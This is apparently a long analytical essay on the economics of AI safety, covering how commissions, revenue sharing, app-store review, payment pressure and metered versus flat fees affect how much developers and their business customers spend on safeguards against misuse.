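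Microsoft also reviewed every flagship model it added to its Azure OpenAI Service before selling it, according to its *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report*. A second check by another company can catch faults the developer missed. It can also tempt the developer to test less, though a developer that sells the same model directly can't rely on a second check for those sales.

Large buyers push in the same direction, and some helped design Anthropic's system for keeping monitoring data in the customer's own storage. AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft also took part, according to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. In Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, the head of information security at the bank Wells Fargo said the bank had helped shape the safeguards "because our industry needs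 them". A bank has more reason than most buyers to want fraud controls, because criminals send fake emails to its customers.

The cloud companies have their own reason to like the system, because customers pay them to store the data and read it back. This income is probably small compared with commissions, but the cloud companies do earn money from this safeguard, whereas other safeguards can lose them customers.

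Customers also can't avoid the safeguards by switching sales channels. Help Net Security reports that the controls will be equivalent whether a customer buys directly or through a cloud company, and Anthropic applies its retention and monitoring rules to its most advanced models wherever it offers them. If the rules differed, fraudsters and some honest customers would choose the cloud company with the loosest ones, and companies that monitored more strictly would lose sales.

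### OpenAI's arrangement with Microsoft

OpenAI and Microsoft's revenue-sharing terms give each company a different reason to invest. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), each company paid the other part of its AI revenue until April 2026. Microsoft's share was 20 percent and covered OpenAI's own products, such as ChatGPT subscriptions. Under the new terms, Microsoft pays OpenAI no revenue share (Microsoft, 2026). OpenAI continues to pay Microsoft the same percentage through 2030, up to a total cap. Quartz (2026), citing a source who spoke to CNBC, reports that the rate is still 20 percent.

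Anthropic pays cloud companies a fee only on sales made through them, so it can avoid the fee by selling directly. OpenAI owes Microsoft a share of its revenue even when it sells subscriptions directly, so Microsoft has a stake in protecting OpenAI's whole business. When a subscriber leaves ChatGPT for a copy of its model, Microsoft loses 20 cents of each dollar the subscriber was paying.

The cap may remove this stake if OpenAI expects to reach it. Suppose the cap were $30bn and OpenAI expected to earn $200bn by 2030. A fifth of that is $40bn, so OpenAI would pay the full $30bn with or without any particular sale. An extra sale today would only bring the final payment closer. In practice OpenAI would keep all of each extra dollar, so it would have as much reason to prevent copying as if it paid no commission. Microsoft would no longer gain 20 cents from each extra dollar and would have only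 its stake as a shareholder.

When Microsoft itself sells OpenAI's models, it keeps the revenue. If OpenAI receives nothing else for those sales, it loses no money when one of Microsoft's customers switches to a copy, but Microsoft does. Microsoft also sees the traffic and employs the reviewers, so it has both the incentive and the means to prevent copying. On Bedrock, these are split between two companies, because Anthropic keeps most of the money while AWS sees the traffic. OpenAI still has a lot to lose from copying through Microsoft's service, since someone can use the answers they collect there to train a rival to ChatGPT, and OpenAI has to rely on Microsoft to notice.

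Comparing Anthropic's and OpenAI's published revenues can give a misleading picture of their incentives, because the two companies record some sales through partners differently. According to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026), if a customer pays $100 for Claude through a cloud company, Anthropic records $100 as revenue and the cloud company's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of some partner sales. The accounting professor Francine McKenna told Axios that the choice depends largely on which company controls the relationship with the client and is responsible to the client. A developer's incentive depends on the money it keeps, which is the same under either method.

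### Contract terms that would restore the incentive

A cloud company could pay a share of the developer's safeguard costs equal to its commission rate. In the earlier illustration, a developer with $100m in revenue spent $4.6m on safeguards when it sold directly and $3.7m when a cloud company kept 35 percent. If the cloud company also paid 35 percent of the safeguard bill, the developer would bear 65 percent of both the cost and the loss. Because the two shares are equal, the developer would again choose $4.6m of safeguards.

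The cloud company would not sign this agreement as it stands, because it would be about $1.2m worse off. It would pay $1.6m towards safeguards, while its lost commission would fall only from about $1.1m to $0.7m. The developer would gain about $1.45m, so a fixed payment of $1.3m from the developer to the cloud company would leave both slightly better off. Paying through a higher commission instead would bring back the original problem. Both companies would also have to agree on what counts as a safeguard, and a developer could be tempted to include ordinary engineering costs in the shared bill.

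Other terms are easier to arrange, and some already exist. According to ConductAtlas' *Layered Model Provider Acceptable Use Policy*, Bedrock customers have to follow each developer's use policy, which the developer can update independently. This lets Anthropic ban a new kind of abuse without renegotiating with AWS, though Anthropic still relies on AWS to find the customers who break the rule. Developers can also now require human review on Bedrock. This settles which company does the review, so neither waits for the other to do it.

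A developer also needs to recognise the same attacker in different channels. A contract could require the cloud company to pass on an anonymous code for each suspicious account, its payment method and the pattern of its requests, but not the text of those requests. AWS's earlier rules on classifier metrics show that a cloud company can share results without sharing conversations. If the codes matched across channels, Anthropic could see, for example, that 300 accounts on Bedrock and 200 on its own service paid with the same cards, and act on them together. Customers who objected to sending their prompts to Anthropic might accept this more readily.

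The right to withdraw a model protects the developer when other safeguards fail. On 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5 and Mythos 5 appeared on Bedrock, AWS reported that Anthropic had asked it to end all users' access to both, citing a US government export-control directive. Other Claude models stayed available, and Fable 5 has since returned. A developer can also use this right to press for monitoring, by holding back its best model until the cloud company agrees to review flagged use.

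How far a developer can press for such terms depends on what else it needs from the cloud company. By November 2026, Anthropic had committed to spend about $121.3bn with Google (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Its commitments to Amazon and Microsoft were $110bn and $44.9bn in the October filing. Anthropic says that moving its work to other suppliers would be slow and costly. It also relies on Amazon and Google to collect much of its money. 龙 reports that customers owed Anthropic $909m at the end of 2025, 60 percent of which was due to come through those two companies. Anthropic's strongest bargaining advantage is that it sells through all three cloud companies, so a customer who wants a model that one of them can't offer can buy it from another.

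## Selling through app stores and model-sharing sites

Many sellers in an app store are small firms that built their product on another company's model. If a fraudster uses one of their apps to write a fake bank email, the store, the app maker and the model developer could each act, but as with cloud resale, each may leave it to the others.

### How a store's review affects a seller's own checks

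Apple and Google check apps before listing them. Their checks can lead sellers to do less testing of their own, as can Microsoft's review of the models it sells. Suppose an app has a 10 percent chance of a fault that invites serious misuse, and a scandal would cost the seller $300,000, making the expected loss $30,000. Proper testing costs $20,000 and finds 80 percent of such faults, so it is worth buying because it reduces the expected loss by $24,000.

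Now suppose the store's reviewers find 60 percent of these faults and let the seller fix them for almost nothing. The expected loss falls to $12,000. Testing would save only $9,600, less than it costs, so the seller stops doing it. Then 40 percent of faults reach users, compared with 20 percent when only the seller tested. If a rejection were expensive, for example because the app missed the holiday season, review would instead lead the seller to test more carefully before submitting.

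Small sellers share a reputation, as rival AI developers do, so each has little reason to protect it. If a scandal over one photo app costs all of a store's photo apps $10m in sales, a maker with 1 percent of those sales loses only $100,000, while a store that takes a 30 percent commission loses $3m. The store therefore has a much stronger reason to protect the shared reputation. But it also earns its commission on an abusive app's sales, whether or not a scandal follows.

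### When the threat of removal works

A store can also remove an app after listing it. Suppose a photo app earns $1m a year, including $200,000 from people who use it to make sexual images of others without their consent. Stopping them would cost the seller $250,000 ($50,000 for a filter and $200,000 in lost sales), while removal would cost the seller the whole $1m. The filter is therefore worth buying if the chance of removal is above 25 percent.

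If the whole $1m came from abuse, a filter would end the business. Even a very high chance of removal would not make adding one worthwhile, because the seller could keep earning until the store acted and then return under another name. The threat of removal works best on sellers who have honest customers to lose.

### "Nudify" apps in Apple's and Google's stores

Apple and Google both ban "nudify" apps, which use AI to make a clothed person in a photograph look undressed. In January 2026, the watchdog group Tech Transparency Project found 55 of them on Google Play and 47 in Apple's store (*Nudify Apps Widely Available in Apple and Google App Stores*). Many had passed review rated as suitable for children as young as four or nine, and together the apps had earned about $117m, according to Business Today's *Apple, Google pull ‘nudify’ apps after probe finds platforms profited*. At a 30 percent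 commission, the two stores would have kept about $35m over the apps' lifetimes. That is very little for companies of their size, so the commission alone probably doesn't explain why the apps stayed.

Apple removed 28 of the "nudify" apps and Google removed 31. Arora (2026), in *AI “Nudify” apps are still slipping through Google and Apple’s app stores*, reports that Apple later restored two after their developers submitted versions that met its rules. In these two cases, the threat of removal seems to have led the developers to comply, as it would a seller with honest customers.

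The stores took down more apps later in the year:

- In April, the same group found 18 apps in Apple's store and 20 in Google's, according to Android Authority (2026). Apple removed 15 and Google seven after inquiries, as IBTimes UK's *'Nudify' Apps Still Appear In Apple, Google Platforms Despite Policy Bans* reported.
- In July, the two companies received cease-and-desist letters from San Francisco over 13 apps (Tate (2026), in *Apple and Google ordered by San Francisco attorney to take action*). Apple then removed several (Pal (2026), in *Apple is finally removing AI apps that can digitally undress anyone*).
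- In November, Apple removed 19 apps after an investigation uncovered a network that hid deepfake tools from its reviewers, according to AppleInsider's *Hundreds of AI apps were part of a network* (2026).

All of these removals followed pressure from outside the stores. A seller's chance of having an app removed may therefore depend on how often journalists, watchdogs and city lawyers look for abusive apps.

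The stores also helped customers find nudify apps. Campaign for Accountability's *TTP Report* (2026) describes autocomplete that suggested new search terms for these apps and store ads that led to them. A store that sells ads can earn money from an abusive app before anyone downloads it.

Some sellers responded to app store review by hiding what they sold. *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store* (Gangwar, 2026) describes a network of more than 400 apps and websites that investigators uncovered in November. The apps looked like harmless tools and showed the deepfake generator only after installation. Stricter review before listing would not catch such an app unless reviewers could also trigger its hidden features.

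Removing an app also does little to stop existing customers from using it. Tech Transparency Project's *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids* (2026) tested accounts for a 13-year-old boy and found that apps kept working after the stores had removed them. The accounts could reach 135 such apps, which had earned $3.9bn in total. That is more than 30 times the January figure, so the list probably includes popular photo and video editors that earn most of their money from other uses. A store would lose a lot of revenue by removing one of those, but it could ask the seller to add a filter.

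Such filters seem feasible. Researchers at Cornell and Georgetown tested 155 face-swapping apps from the two stores, according to the publication Indicator. They could make nonconsensual sexual images with 109 of the apps, and 16 others refused only some attempts, which leaves up to 30 that refused every time. If these small sellers can block such images, the others probably could too, but they have little reason to.

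Customers can leave bad reviews when an app's safeguards annoy them. *Understanding the Challenges and Opportunities of Generative AI Apps* (AlMulla, Assi and Hassan, 2025) analysed about a million Google Play reviews of 171 AI apps and found that balancing content moderation with creative freedom was one of three main challenges. Because reviews are public, complaints about a filter may also put off new customers. The people a nudify app harms usually aren't its customers, so they have little reason to review it.

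A store may also hesitate to remove a large seller. In January 2026, users of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, were making sexualised images of real people, and Grok was the top unpaid result when researchers searched Apple's store for "nudify". Apple World Today's *Apple and Google’s app stores continue to host dozens of ‘nudify’ apps* (2026) reports that Apple threatened to remove Grok but didn't. Business Today reports that xAI limited image editing to paying users and blocked it in some regions amid pressure from several governments.

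OpenAI opened a store for custom chatbots in January 2024, and it both runs the store and develops the model behind the chatbots. A chatbot's author writes its instructions and can attach files, but OpenAI runs the model. If a harmful chatbot gets past review, the model's refusals and OpenAI's filters can still stop some of its answers. Apple has no such control over the answers when an app uses another company's model. But a chatbot's author has even less reason than an app maker to add safeguards, because the public will probably blame OpenAI for what the chatbot writes.

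### Double margins and piracy

A store's commission also affects how much the seller and the store spend to prevent copying. Economists have studied this effect for music, films and software.

*The Invisible Hand of Piracy* (Kim, Lahiri and Dey, 2018) models a maker that sells to a shop, which sells to the public. Kim (2016) sets out the full model in *Essays on the Issue of Piracy in the Market of Information Goods*. Suppose 100 people want a piece of software, and the most they would pay ranges evenly from nothing to $100. Extra copies cost nothing to make. A single firm that sold directly would charge $50, sell 50 copies and earn $2,500.

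When a maker sells through a shop, each company adds its own margin. If the maker charges the shop $50 and the shop charges customers $75, only 25 people buy, so the maker earns $1,250 and the shop earns $625. Together they earn less than the single firm, and customers pay more. Economists call this double marginalisation.

Suppose people can also get a pirated copy that they value three quarters as much as the original, but they risk a penalty. The table shows the results of Kim's formulas at different levels of enforcement.

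| Expected penalty for piracy | Shop's price | Buyers | Pirates | Maker's profit | Shop's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $26 | 35 | 52 | $613 | $306 |
| $35 | $47 | 53 | None | $1,778 | $711 |
| $50 | $67 | 33 | None | $1,944 | $278 |
| $64 or more | $75 | 25 | None | $1,250 | $625 |

When the penalty is only $10, piracy is so attractive that the maker and the shop each earn about half of what they would earn without it. At $35, nobody pirates the software, but the shop keeps its price at $47, close to the $50 that a single firm would charge, because some customers would turn to piracy if it charged more. The maker, the shop and the customers are all better off than they would be if piracy were impossible. With a $50 penalty, the maker is still better off, but the shop is worse off.

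In this example, the maker would prefer a penalty of about $45 and the shop would prefer one of about $32. Neither would pay for enforcement stricter than its preferred level. If the copy is more than eight ninths as good as the original, no level of enforcement leaves both companies better off than they would be without piracy.

Kim, Lahiri and Dey (2018) argue in *Piracy could be a blessing in disguise for content supply chains* that competition between shops would not have the same effect, because it limits only the shops' margins, whereas piracy limits the maker's margin too. They suggest that this could be why the television network HBO did little about piracy of *Game of Thrones*, whose seventh season had a billion illegal downloads and 16.1 million legal views, but they offer no evidence of HBO's actual reasons. They also warn companies not to endorse piracy, because both the maker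 and the shops lose when it is rampant.

### Wholesale and agency contracts

Kim's main example uses a wholesale contract, in which the shop buys at a wholesale price and decides what customers pay. App stores usually use an agency contract, in which the maker sets the price and pays the store a commission. *Fighting Together* (Mandal and Roy, 2025) compares the two contracts when customers can get a pirated copy for free. In the paper, the maker chooses the quality of its product, and the store chooses how much to spend on making piracy harder, for example by monitoring for illegal copies.

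A store's commission takes money from the developer, but Mandal and Roy argue that it also gives the store a reason to protect the product. A store that keeps 30 percent of each sale loses twice as much when a pirated copy replaces a sale as one that keeps 15 percent, so it spends more to stop piracy. If that spending makes the pirated copy worse, the developer can charge more.

The table applies formulas from Mandal and Roy's *E-Companion to “Fighting Together”* to the same 100 customers. For simplicity, the product's quality is fixed and costs nothing.

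| Quality of the copy | Commission | Store's protection lowers the copy's value by | Maker's price | Maker's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% of the original | 15% | 2.8% | $13.55 | $576 |
| 75% of the original | 30% | 5.6% | $14.61 | $511 |
| 95% of the original | 15% | 3.6% | $4.19 | $178 |
| 95% of the original | 30% | 7.1% | $5.88 | $206 |

Prices are low because customers pay only for what the original offers beyond a free copy. When the copy is 75 percent as good, the extra protection doesn't make up for the higher commission. When it is 95 percent as good, even a little protection lets the maker charge much more, so the maker earns 16 percent more at the higher commission.

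A higher commission can raise the maker's profit only if the copy is more than about 83 percent as good as the original. If the commission is already 30 percent, the copy must be at least about 92 percent as good for a further increase to raise profit. A higher commission may also lead the maker to improve its product, because better protection makes quality more profitable. This can happen when the copy is at least about 73 percent as good, but only within a limited range of costs.

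A wholesale contract sometimes works better than an agency contract because the store sets its own margin. If the product's quality is the same, that margin gives the store as much reason to fight piracy as a 25 percent commission would. For example, if a pirated copy is 98 percent as good as the original, the maker earns $76 and the store $3 under an agency contract with a 5 percent commission. Under a wholesale contract, they earn $100 and $31.

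This advantage disappears at the commissions that large app stores usually charge. Both companies prefer the wholesale contract only if the commission is below about 14.6 percent and the copy is at least 94 percent as good as the original. Mandal and Roy treat the commission as an industry standard that the two companies can't change. If they could negotiate it, they might agree on a higher commission.

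Based on the study, NEOMA (2026), the business school where Mandal works, advises courts to be cautious about ordering stores to cut commissions. It also warns that the lower rates for small sellers may leave them with less protection. The study supports this advice only when the pirated copy is very close to the original. Otherwise, a lower commission leaves the maker with more money.

### What an AI seller can learn from these results

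Kim's result depends on a second margin, and a percentage commission doesn't create one if extra copies cost nothing to produce. The price that brings in the most revenue also leaves the maker with the most after the store takes 30 percent, so the maker still charges $50. There is then no excessive price for piracy to push down. Kim notes that the result does carry over to agency contracts in which the maker pays the store a fixed fee per copy.

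AI products also cost money to run. If each customer in the example cost $20 to serve, a seller would charge $60 directly and about $64 through a store with a 30 percent commission. This increase is much smaller than the one in Kim's example, from $50 to $75. The double margin can be larger when an app maker buys access to a model at a metered price and then sets its own price for the app. A cheap copy of the model might hold down both margins. But rival developers already do this, so an AI developer would probably gain less from copying than Kim's maker, which has no rivals.

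Mandal and Roy's result depends on the store being able to make copying harder. Apple can remove an app that imitates another, and a store can help protect model files inside an app. But the store doesn't see the requests that a phone sends to an app maker's server, so it can't stop someone from collecting the model's answers for distillation. Raising Apple's commission would not change that. Fereidouni and Vijairaghavan, in *Fair Play for Fair Pay*, study a company that shares its revenue with an internet provider, which can block piracy. They find that this can reduce piracy and raise the company's profit without lowering the provider's. An AI developer might similarly gain more from paying its hosting company than from paying an app store.

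A copied AI model also differs from a pirated film because someone has to pay to run it. This makes copying less of a threat than in Mandal and Roy's calculations, though a rival that runs the copy as a service can still take many customers at once.

Neither result is a reason for a seller to spend less on preventing misuse. Both models include only the harm that copying does to the companies that would otherwise have sold the product, and leave out any harm a user might do with a copy. An AI company could gain from moderate copying while the public was harmed by a copy that doesn't refuse dangerous requests. A higher commission can also make misuse worse, because the store earns more from abusive apps.

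### Model-sharing sites and deepfake video

Model-sharing sites usually let people download models for free, so neither the site nor the developer earns a commission when someone misuses one. In *Video Deepfake Abuse*, Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025) studied which video models people used to make sexual content. They chose ten popular families of open-weight models from Hugging Face and counted search results for each on Reddit, Civitai and a site that archives Civitai's models.

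On the sexual Reddit forums the researchers searched, Stable Video Diffusion, from the British company Stability AI, accounted for 46 percent of the results and Alibaba's Wan 2.x for 40 percent. On general AI forums, their shares were 24 and 16 percent. Wan accounted for 94 percent of the sexual videos on Civitai, but also for 91 percent of the other videos there, so its general popularity explains most of that figure. The researchers counted all sexual content because they couldn't tell which images lacked the subject's consent.

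Civitai was by far the most prominent site for models that specialise in sexual content. In 2024, its users trained 446,000 small add-on files that adapt a model to a particular person or style. In May 2026, researchers searched Civitai and Hugging Face for words that people often use for abusive models and found more than 29,000 results. A suggestive name doesn't prove that a model is abusive, but removing even a fraction of these results would take far more work than checking a few large developers.

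Stability AI's image models offer the best evidence that developers can reduce abuse before a model reaches a model-sharing site. The company trained Stable Diffusion 1.x on web images that included pornography, but filtered out adult content before training version 2.x. Searches on Civitai for three sexual terms returned at least 179,345 results for 1.x and 128 for 2.x. Users could have retrained 2.x on adult content, but few seem to have done so.

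Stability AI lost users because of this safeguard. Some complained that version 2 was too heavily censored, and one wrote that people had abandoned it because it couldn't make sexual content. The company appears to have gone back to training on sexual images for its next model, SDXL, and a search for SDXL returned more than 300,000 results. Other changes to the models may explain part of these differences. Still, the episode suggests that developers who want their models to be popular on model-sharing sites have a reason to leave out the most effective safeguard.

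Developers also risk little by not reporting their safeguards. None of the ten developers reported training its model to resist being retrained for sexual content, or releasing it in stages to find problems before full release. Kamachee and colleagues asked all ten for more information, and only one replied. Without such reports, customers and regulators can't easily tell careful developers from careless ones, so careful developers get little credit.

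The researchers argue that safeguards can still help after one unprotected model is available, because many offenders are teenagers with little technical skill who may give up if the task becomes harder. They cite a study which found that removing links to pirated content from search results raised legal sales by 11 to 14 percent. Apple and Google could similarly stop their stores from suggesting searches for nudify apps, probably at very little cost.

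Keeping a model on the developer's servers doesn't guarantee that the developer will prevent misuse either. In January 2026, xAI's chatbot Grok made 7,751 sexualised images in its peak hour. xAI could see the requests and had deliberately allowed some sexual content.

### Payment companies and Civitai

Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025 because of new regulations and pressure from payment companies. 404 Media reported that the site also lost its credit card processor that year. Civitai had hosted such models for years, so the threat of losing payments seems to have led it to act when concern for its reputation had not.

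A payment company can make a stronger threat than a store that removes one app, because a site without card payments may lose all its paying customers. A site that earns 10 percent of its revenue from models of real people would remove them to keep the other 90 percent. If all its revenue came from such models, it would look for another way to take payments.

A payment company also loses less than an app store by refusing a business. If it charged 3 percent, it would have earned about $3.5m on the $117m that users spent on the nudify apps in the January report, while the stores could have kept $35m. But the low fee gives a payment company little reason to distinguish abuse from lawful adult content. It can avoid the risk by refusing both, which hurts the sites and their customers.

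The threat only affects sites that need the payment company. Hugging Face, where users re-uploaded the banned models, offers free downloads. Its rules prohibited the models, but some stayed up for nearly five months despite repeated requests to remove them.

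## How fees and bargaining divide safety work between developers and their business customers

Suppose a travel agency builds a chatbot on a developer's model. If the chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency loses the traveller's trust and may face a fine. Both companies can make such errors rarer. The developer can improve the model for all its business customers at once, and the agency can train its own version on its own data. How they divide this work depends partly on how the agency pays for the model.

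### Four decisions

Tsoy uses the travel agencies as an example for a model with one developer and several competing business customers. The companies decide in this order:

1. The developer chooses how much safety training to do.
2. Each customer bargains separately with the developer over the fee.
3. Each customer chooses how much safety training to add.
4. The customers decide how much to sell, which determines their prices.

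Each company looks ahead, so the economic model is easiest to follow from its fourth and last step, where a customer with lower costs sells more and takes sales from its rivals. The AI model makes the customer's work cheaper, but it also causes accidents, which cost the customer money in proportion to its sales. Safety training reduces these accidents, though each extra batch of training examples helps less than the one before.

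At the third step, a customer therefore keeps training until another batch would cost more than it would save. This gives the customer a target level of safety that doesn't depend on how much the developer has done. The customer makes up the difference if the developer's model falls short of the target, and adds nothing if the model already meets it.

The developer's examples are more general than the customer's, so they help less with any one customer's work. Tsoy assumes that n batches of examples from the developer are worth n^ρ of the customer's own, where ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how well the developer's data transfers to the customer's work. If ρ is 0.5, 100 batches from the developer are worth 10 of the customer's. But the developer's batches help every customer, unlike a customer's own, which help only that customer.

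At the second step, the developer and the customer divide what the customer gains from having the model. The developer's share, φ, reflects its bargaining power. The developer has already paid for training by then, so it bears the whole cost but collects only part of the benefit.

### Why the developer does too little and customers too much

Suppose five customers sell similar products and ρ is 0.5. A batch of examples costs the developer $10,000 and a customer $80,000, perhaps because the customer has to hire specialists to write them. The developer gets half of the gains (φ = 0.5), and each customer's target is equivalent to 30 of its own batches. The table applies Tsoy's formulas to these hypothetical figures and counts the model's original safety as the developer's first batch, which costs nothing.

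| Case | Developer's batches | Batches each customer adds | Final level | Total cost of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer does no safety training | 1 | 29 | 30 | $11.6m |
| Metered fee | 50 | 23 | 30 | $9.7m |
| Flat fee | 100 | 20 | 30 | $9.0m |
| Cheapest way to reach the target | 400 | 10 | 30 | $8.0m |

With a flat fee, the developer stops at 100 batches. The 100th batch costs it $10,000 and saves the five customers $20,000 in total, half of which the developer collects. The customers would gain if they paid for more, but each bargains alone and benefits from an extra batch whether or not it helped pay. The industry therefore spends about $1m more than necessary, though the final products are equally safe because the customers do the remaining safety work themselves.

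Because customers compete with one another, they do more training than would maximize the industry's total profit. An agency that makes its chatbot safer lowers its costs and takes sales from other agencies. Those sales are a gain for the agency, but not for the industry as a whole. If accidents halve whenever the safety level doubles, the combined profit of the five customers and the developer is highest at a level of about 17, with the developer doing all the training, whereas the customers aim for 30.

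That doesn't make 30 too safe for the public. Tsoy also calculates a "market welfare" that adds consumers' gains from the products to the companies' profits. In this example it is highest at a level of about 28, but it leaves out accidents that hurt consumers without costing the companies anything. Tsoy adds this harm in an appendix. If every dollar of avoidable accident costs came with another dollar of uncompensated harm to consumers, the best level would be about 37, and the customers would be doing too little.

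More competition doesn't necessarily make the products safer, either. With ten customers instead of five, each sells less and loses less to accidents, so the target falls from 30 to about 23. The developer has more customers to earn from and quadruples its training to 400 batches, but the customers cut theirs by more than that increase.

If customers' own data were so expensive that they left all the training to the developer, it could even do more training than would maximise industry profit, because it would collect a share of what each customer gains at rivals' expense.

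### Metered and flat fees

In Tsoy's model, a business customer on a "flat fee" pays a lump sum plus the developer's computing cost for whatever it uses, unlike a subscriber on a consumer plan, who pays nothing for extra use. With a metered fee, the developer instead makes its profit by charging more than the computing cost for each token.

Let S be a customer's gain from having the model, before it pays the developer's profit, and let f be the developer's profit on each unit the customer sells. Each customer sells Mq* units, where M is the number of consumers and q* is the amount each consumer buys from that customer, so the developer earns a profit of Mq* · f from each customer.

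The fee costs the customer B · f, where B is the profit it loses for each dollar added to f. The two companies settle on a fee that costs the customer φS, which means that f = φS/B. The developer then collects:

φS · Mq*/B

With a flat fee, B equals Mq*. The lump sum doesn't change how much the customer sells, so every dollar the customer gives up reaches the developer. (Tsoy spreads the lump sum over the customer's sales so that f means the same thing for both fees.) With a metered fee, B equals A:

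A = 2(2 + g(m − 2))Mq* / ((2 − g)(2 + g(m − 1)))

Here m is the number of competing customers, and g measures how similar their products are, from just above 0 for unrelated products to almost 1 for nearly identical ones. For m = 5 and g = 0.8, the numerator is 2 × 4.4 × Mq* = 8.8Mq* and the denominator is 1.2 × 5.2 = 6.24, so A is about 1.41Mq*.

A metered fee thus costs the customer $1.41 for every dollar that reaches the developer. The customer loses the extra 41 cents because a higher price per token raises its cost per sale, and its rivals respond by selling more. Suppose a customer gains $10m from the model and the developer has half the bargaining power. Either fee costs the customer $5m, but the developer collects $5m with a flat fee and only about $3.5m with a metered one.

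The developer's reward for safety training shrinks in the same proportion. An extra batch from the developer reduces the training that each customer has to buy, which raises S. The developer collects φ · Mq*/B of this saving from each of its m customers, and it stops when its income from the last batch equals the cost. If C is the cost of a batch to a customer and D the cost to the developer, it stops at:

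n = (m · φ · ρ · (Mq*/B) · C/D)^(1/(1 − ρ))

When ρ is 0.5, the developer does about half as much safety training under metered fees as under flat fees, or 50 batches instead of 100 in the example. A metered fee multiplies the bracket by 1/1.41, or 0.71, and the exponent is 2, so the amount of training is multiplied by 0.71 squared, or 0.50.

The size of the gap depends on the market. If the five customers sold quite different products, with g at 0.2, a metered fee would reduce the developer's training by only about 6 percent. If g stayed at 0.8 but the developer's data transferred better, with ρ at 0.8, the fee would reduce it by about 82 percent. A metered fee therefore reduces the developer's training most when that training would be most useful to customers.

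As long as the customers also train, they make up the difference, and the fee changes only who does the work and what it costs. When the developer does all the training, the fee affects the final product. With the same assumptions about accidents and ρ at 0.5, a metered fee then reduces the developer's training by about 20 percent and the final level of safety by about 11 percent.

Metered fees are nevertheless normal between developers and business customers. According to *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025), developers usually charge firms by the amount of data they use to adapt a model and then by how much they use the adapted model. One possible reason is that customers prefer metered fees. A metered fee raises costs for all five customers, so they all raise their prices, and Tsoy's formulas imply that they pass on about 81 cents of each extra dollar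 of cost per unit. In the $10m example, each customer would be only about $1.4m worse off if its rivals paid the same fee, compared with $5m for a lump sum. The public would pay most of the difference. A developer with thousands of small customers also can't easily negotiate a lump sum with each of them.

If customers could switch to a cheaper alternative, such as another developer's model or an open-weight one, they would bargain for a lower fee. But an extra batch of training from their current developer would still save them the same amount, and the developer would still collect the same share of that saving. Tsoy therefore finds that rivals reduce the developer's profit but leave its training unchanged, unless profit falls so far that the developer leaves the market.

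### When a safety rule makes the product less safe

A developer can do less safety work when its business customer fixes every gap it leaves. *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2026) shows that a government can accidentally let the developer do even less. In the paper's model, a developer first brings a product to some level of safety and performance, a business customer then improves it, and the two share the revenue. A rule can set a minimum level of safety for either company or for both.

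Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) worked through a simpler case, with safety alone, in an earlier version of the paper. In dollar terms, suppose each unit of safety brings in $100m of revenue, which the companies split equally. Each company's cost is $100m times the square of the units of safety it adds, so adding 0.25 units costs $6.25m.

| Rule | Developer's level | Final level | Developer's profit | Customer's profit |
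|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | $18.8m | $18.8m |
| Customer must reach 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | $20.0m | $4.0m |
| Customer must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | $24.5m | $0.5m |
| Customer must reach 1.00 | 0.29 | 1.00 | $41.4m | Nothing |
| Developer must reach 0.50 and customer 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | $25.0m | $25.0m |

Without a rule, the customer adds 0.25 to whatever the developer delivers. If the developer did nothing, the product would reach only 0.25. The developer would save $6.25m, but its share of the revenue would fall by $12.5m, so it keeps investing.

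A rule that the customer must bring the product's safety to 0.40 leads the developer to stop investing. If the developer does nothing, the customer has to reach 0.40 alone, so the developer still saves $6.25m but now loses only $5m of revenue. The product becomes 20 percent less safe than it was without the rule. Laufer's Fast Company Middle East article *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* compares this to a rule that makes restaurants inspect all their ingredients but requires nothing of large suppliers, who may then relax their own checks.

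In this example, the rule reduces safety only if it sets a minimum between 0.375 and 0.50. A lower minimum changes nothing, and a higher one makes the product safer. The harmful range depends on how the companies split the revenue. If the developer kept only 20 percent, it would have less to gain from stopping, and the range would narrow to between 0.45 and 0.50.

A strict safety rule for the customer alone makes the product safer, but it lets the developer take all the profit and do only enough safety work to keep the customer in business. A strict rule for both companies makes the product just as safe and leaves both better off than they were without any rule. Promises alone wouldn't achieve this, because the customer would earn more by breaking its promise once the developer had done its part, and the developer knows this. A contract that set a minimum level of safety work for each company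 could replace the rule, but only if each could check the other's work.

Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak rule for the customer will backfire whenever costs follow this pattern and the companies would have invested in both safety and performance without a rule. A rule for the developer alone never backfires. They also simulated 49,686 games in which the companies negotiated how to split the revenue, already knowing the rule. Some rules still backfired, but only within a narrow range and with modest effects on safety. In their example, a minimum safety level of 0.49 lowered the final level from 0.50 to 0.49.

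### Why the two models disagree

Tsoy finds no minimum safety requirement that makes the product less safe. The main reason seems to be how the models treat the cost of safety training. In Laufer and colleagues' model, each additional bit of safety costs more than the last, so a customer adds a fixed amount however safe the developer's model already is. A rule forces the customer to fill a gap it would otherwise have left, which gives the developer a reason to do less. In Tsoy's model, every batch of safety training costs the same and each one helps less than the last, so the customer trains up to a fixed level even without a rule. The developer already relies on this, so a weak rule gives it no new reason to cut back.

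In the example with a target of 30, a rule that requires a level of 25 changes nothing. If the rule requires 40, each customer adds 30 batches instead of 20 and the developer keeps doing 100. If the rule requires the developer to do 400 batches, the customers cut their own training and the level stays at 30, but the industry saves about $1m. Very strict rules can do harm in Tsoy's model, because customers may stop using AI or the developer may leave the market.

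Tsoy also notes that Laufer and colleagues leave out competition between customers and model bargaining less directly. Competition gives Tsoy's customers a stronger reason to prevent accidents, but it mostly changes the level of a target they would have anyway. Bargaining can't be the whole explanation either, because rules also backfire in Laufer and colleagues' simulations with negotiated revenue shares. But the timing differs, since Tsoy's developer negotiates its fee after paying for its training, while Laufer and colleagues' companies agree on a split before either invests.

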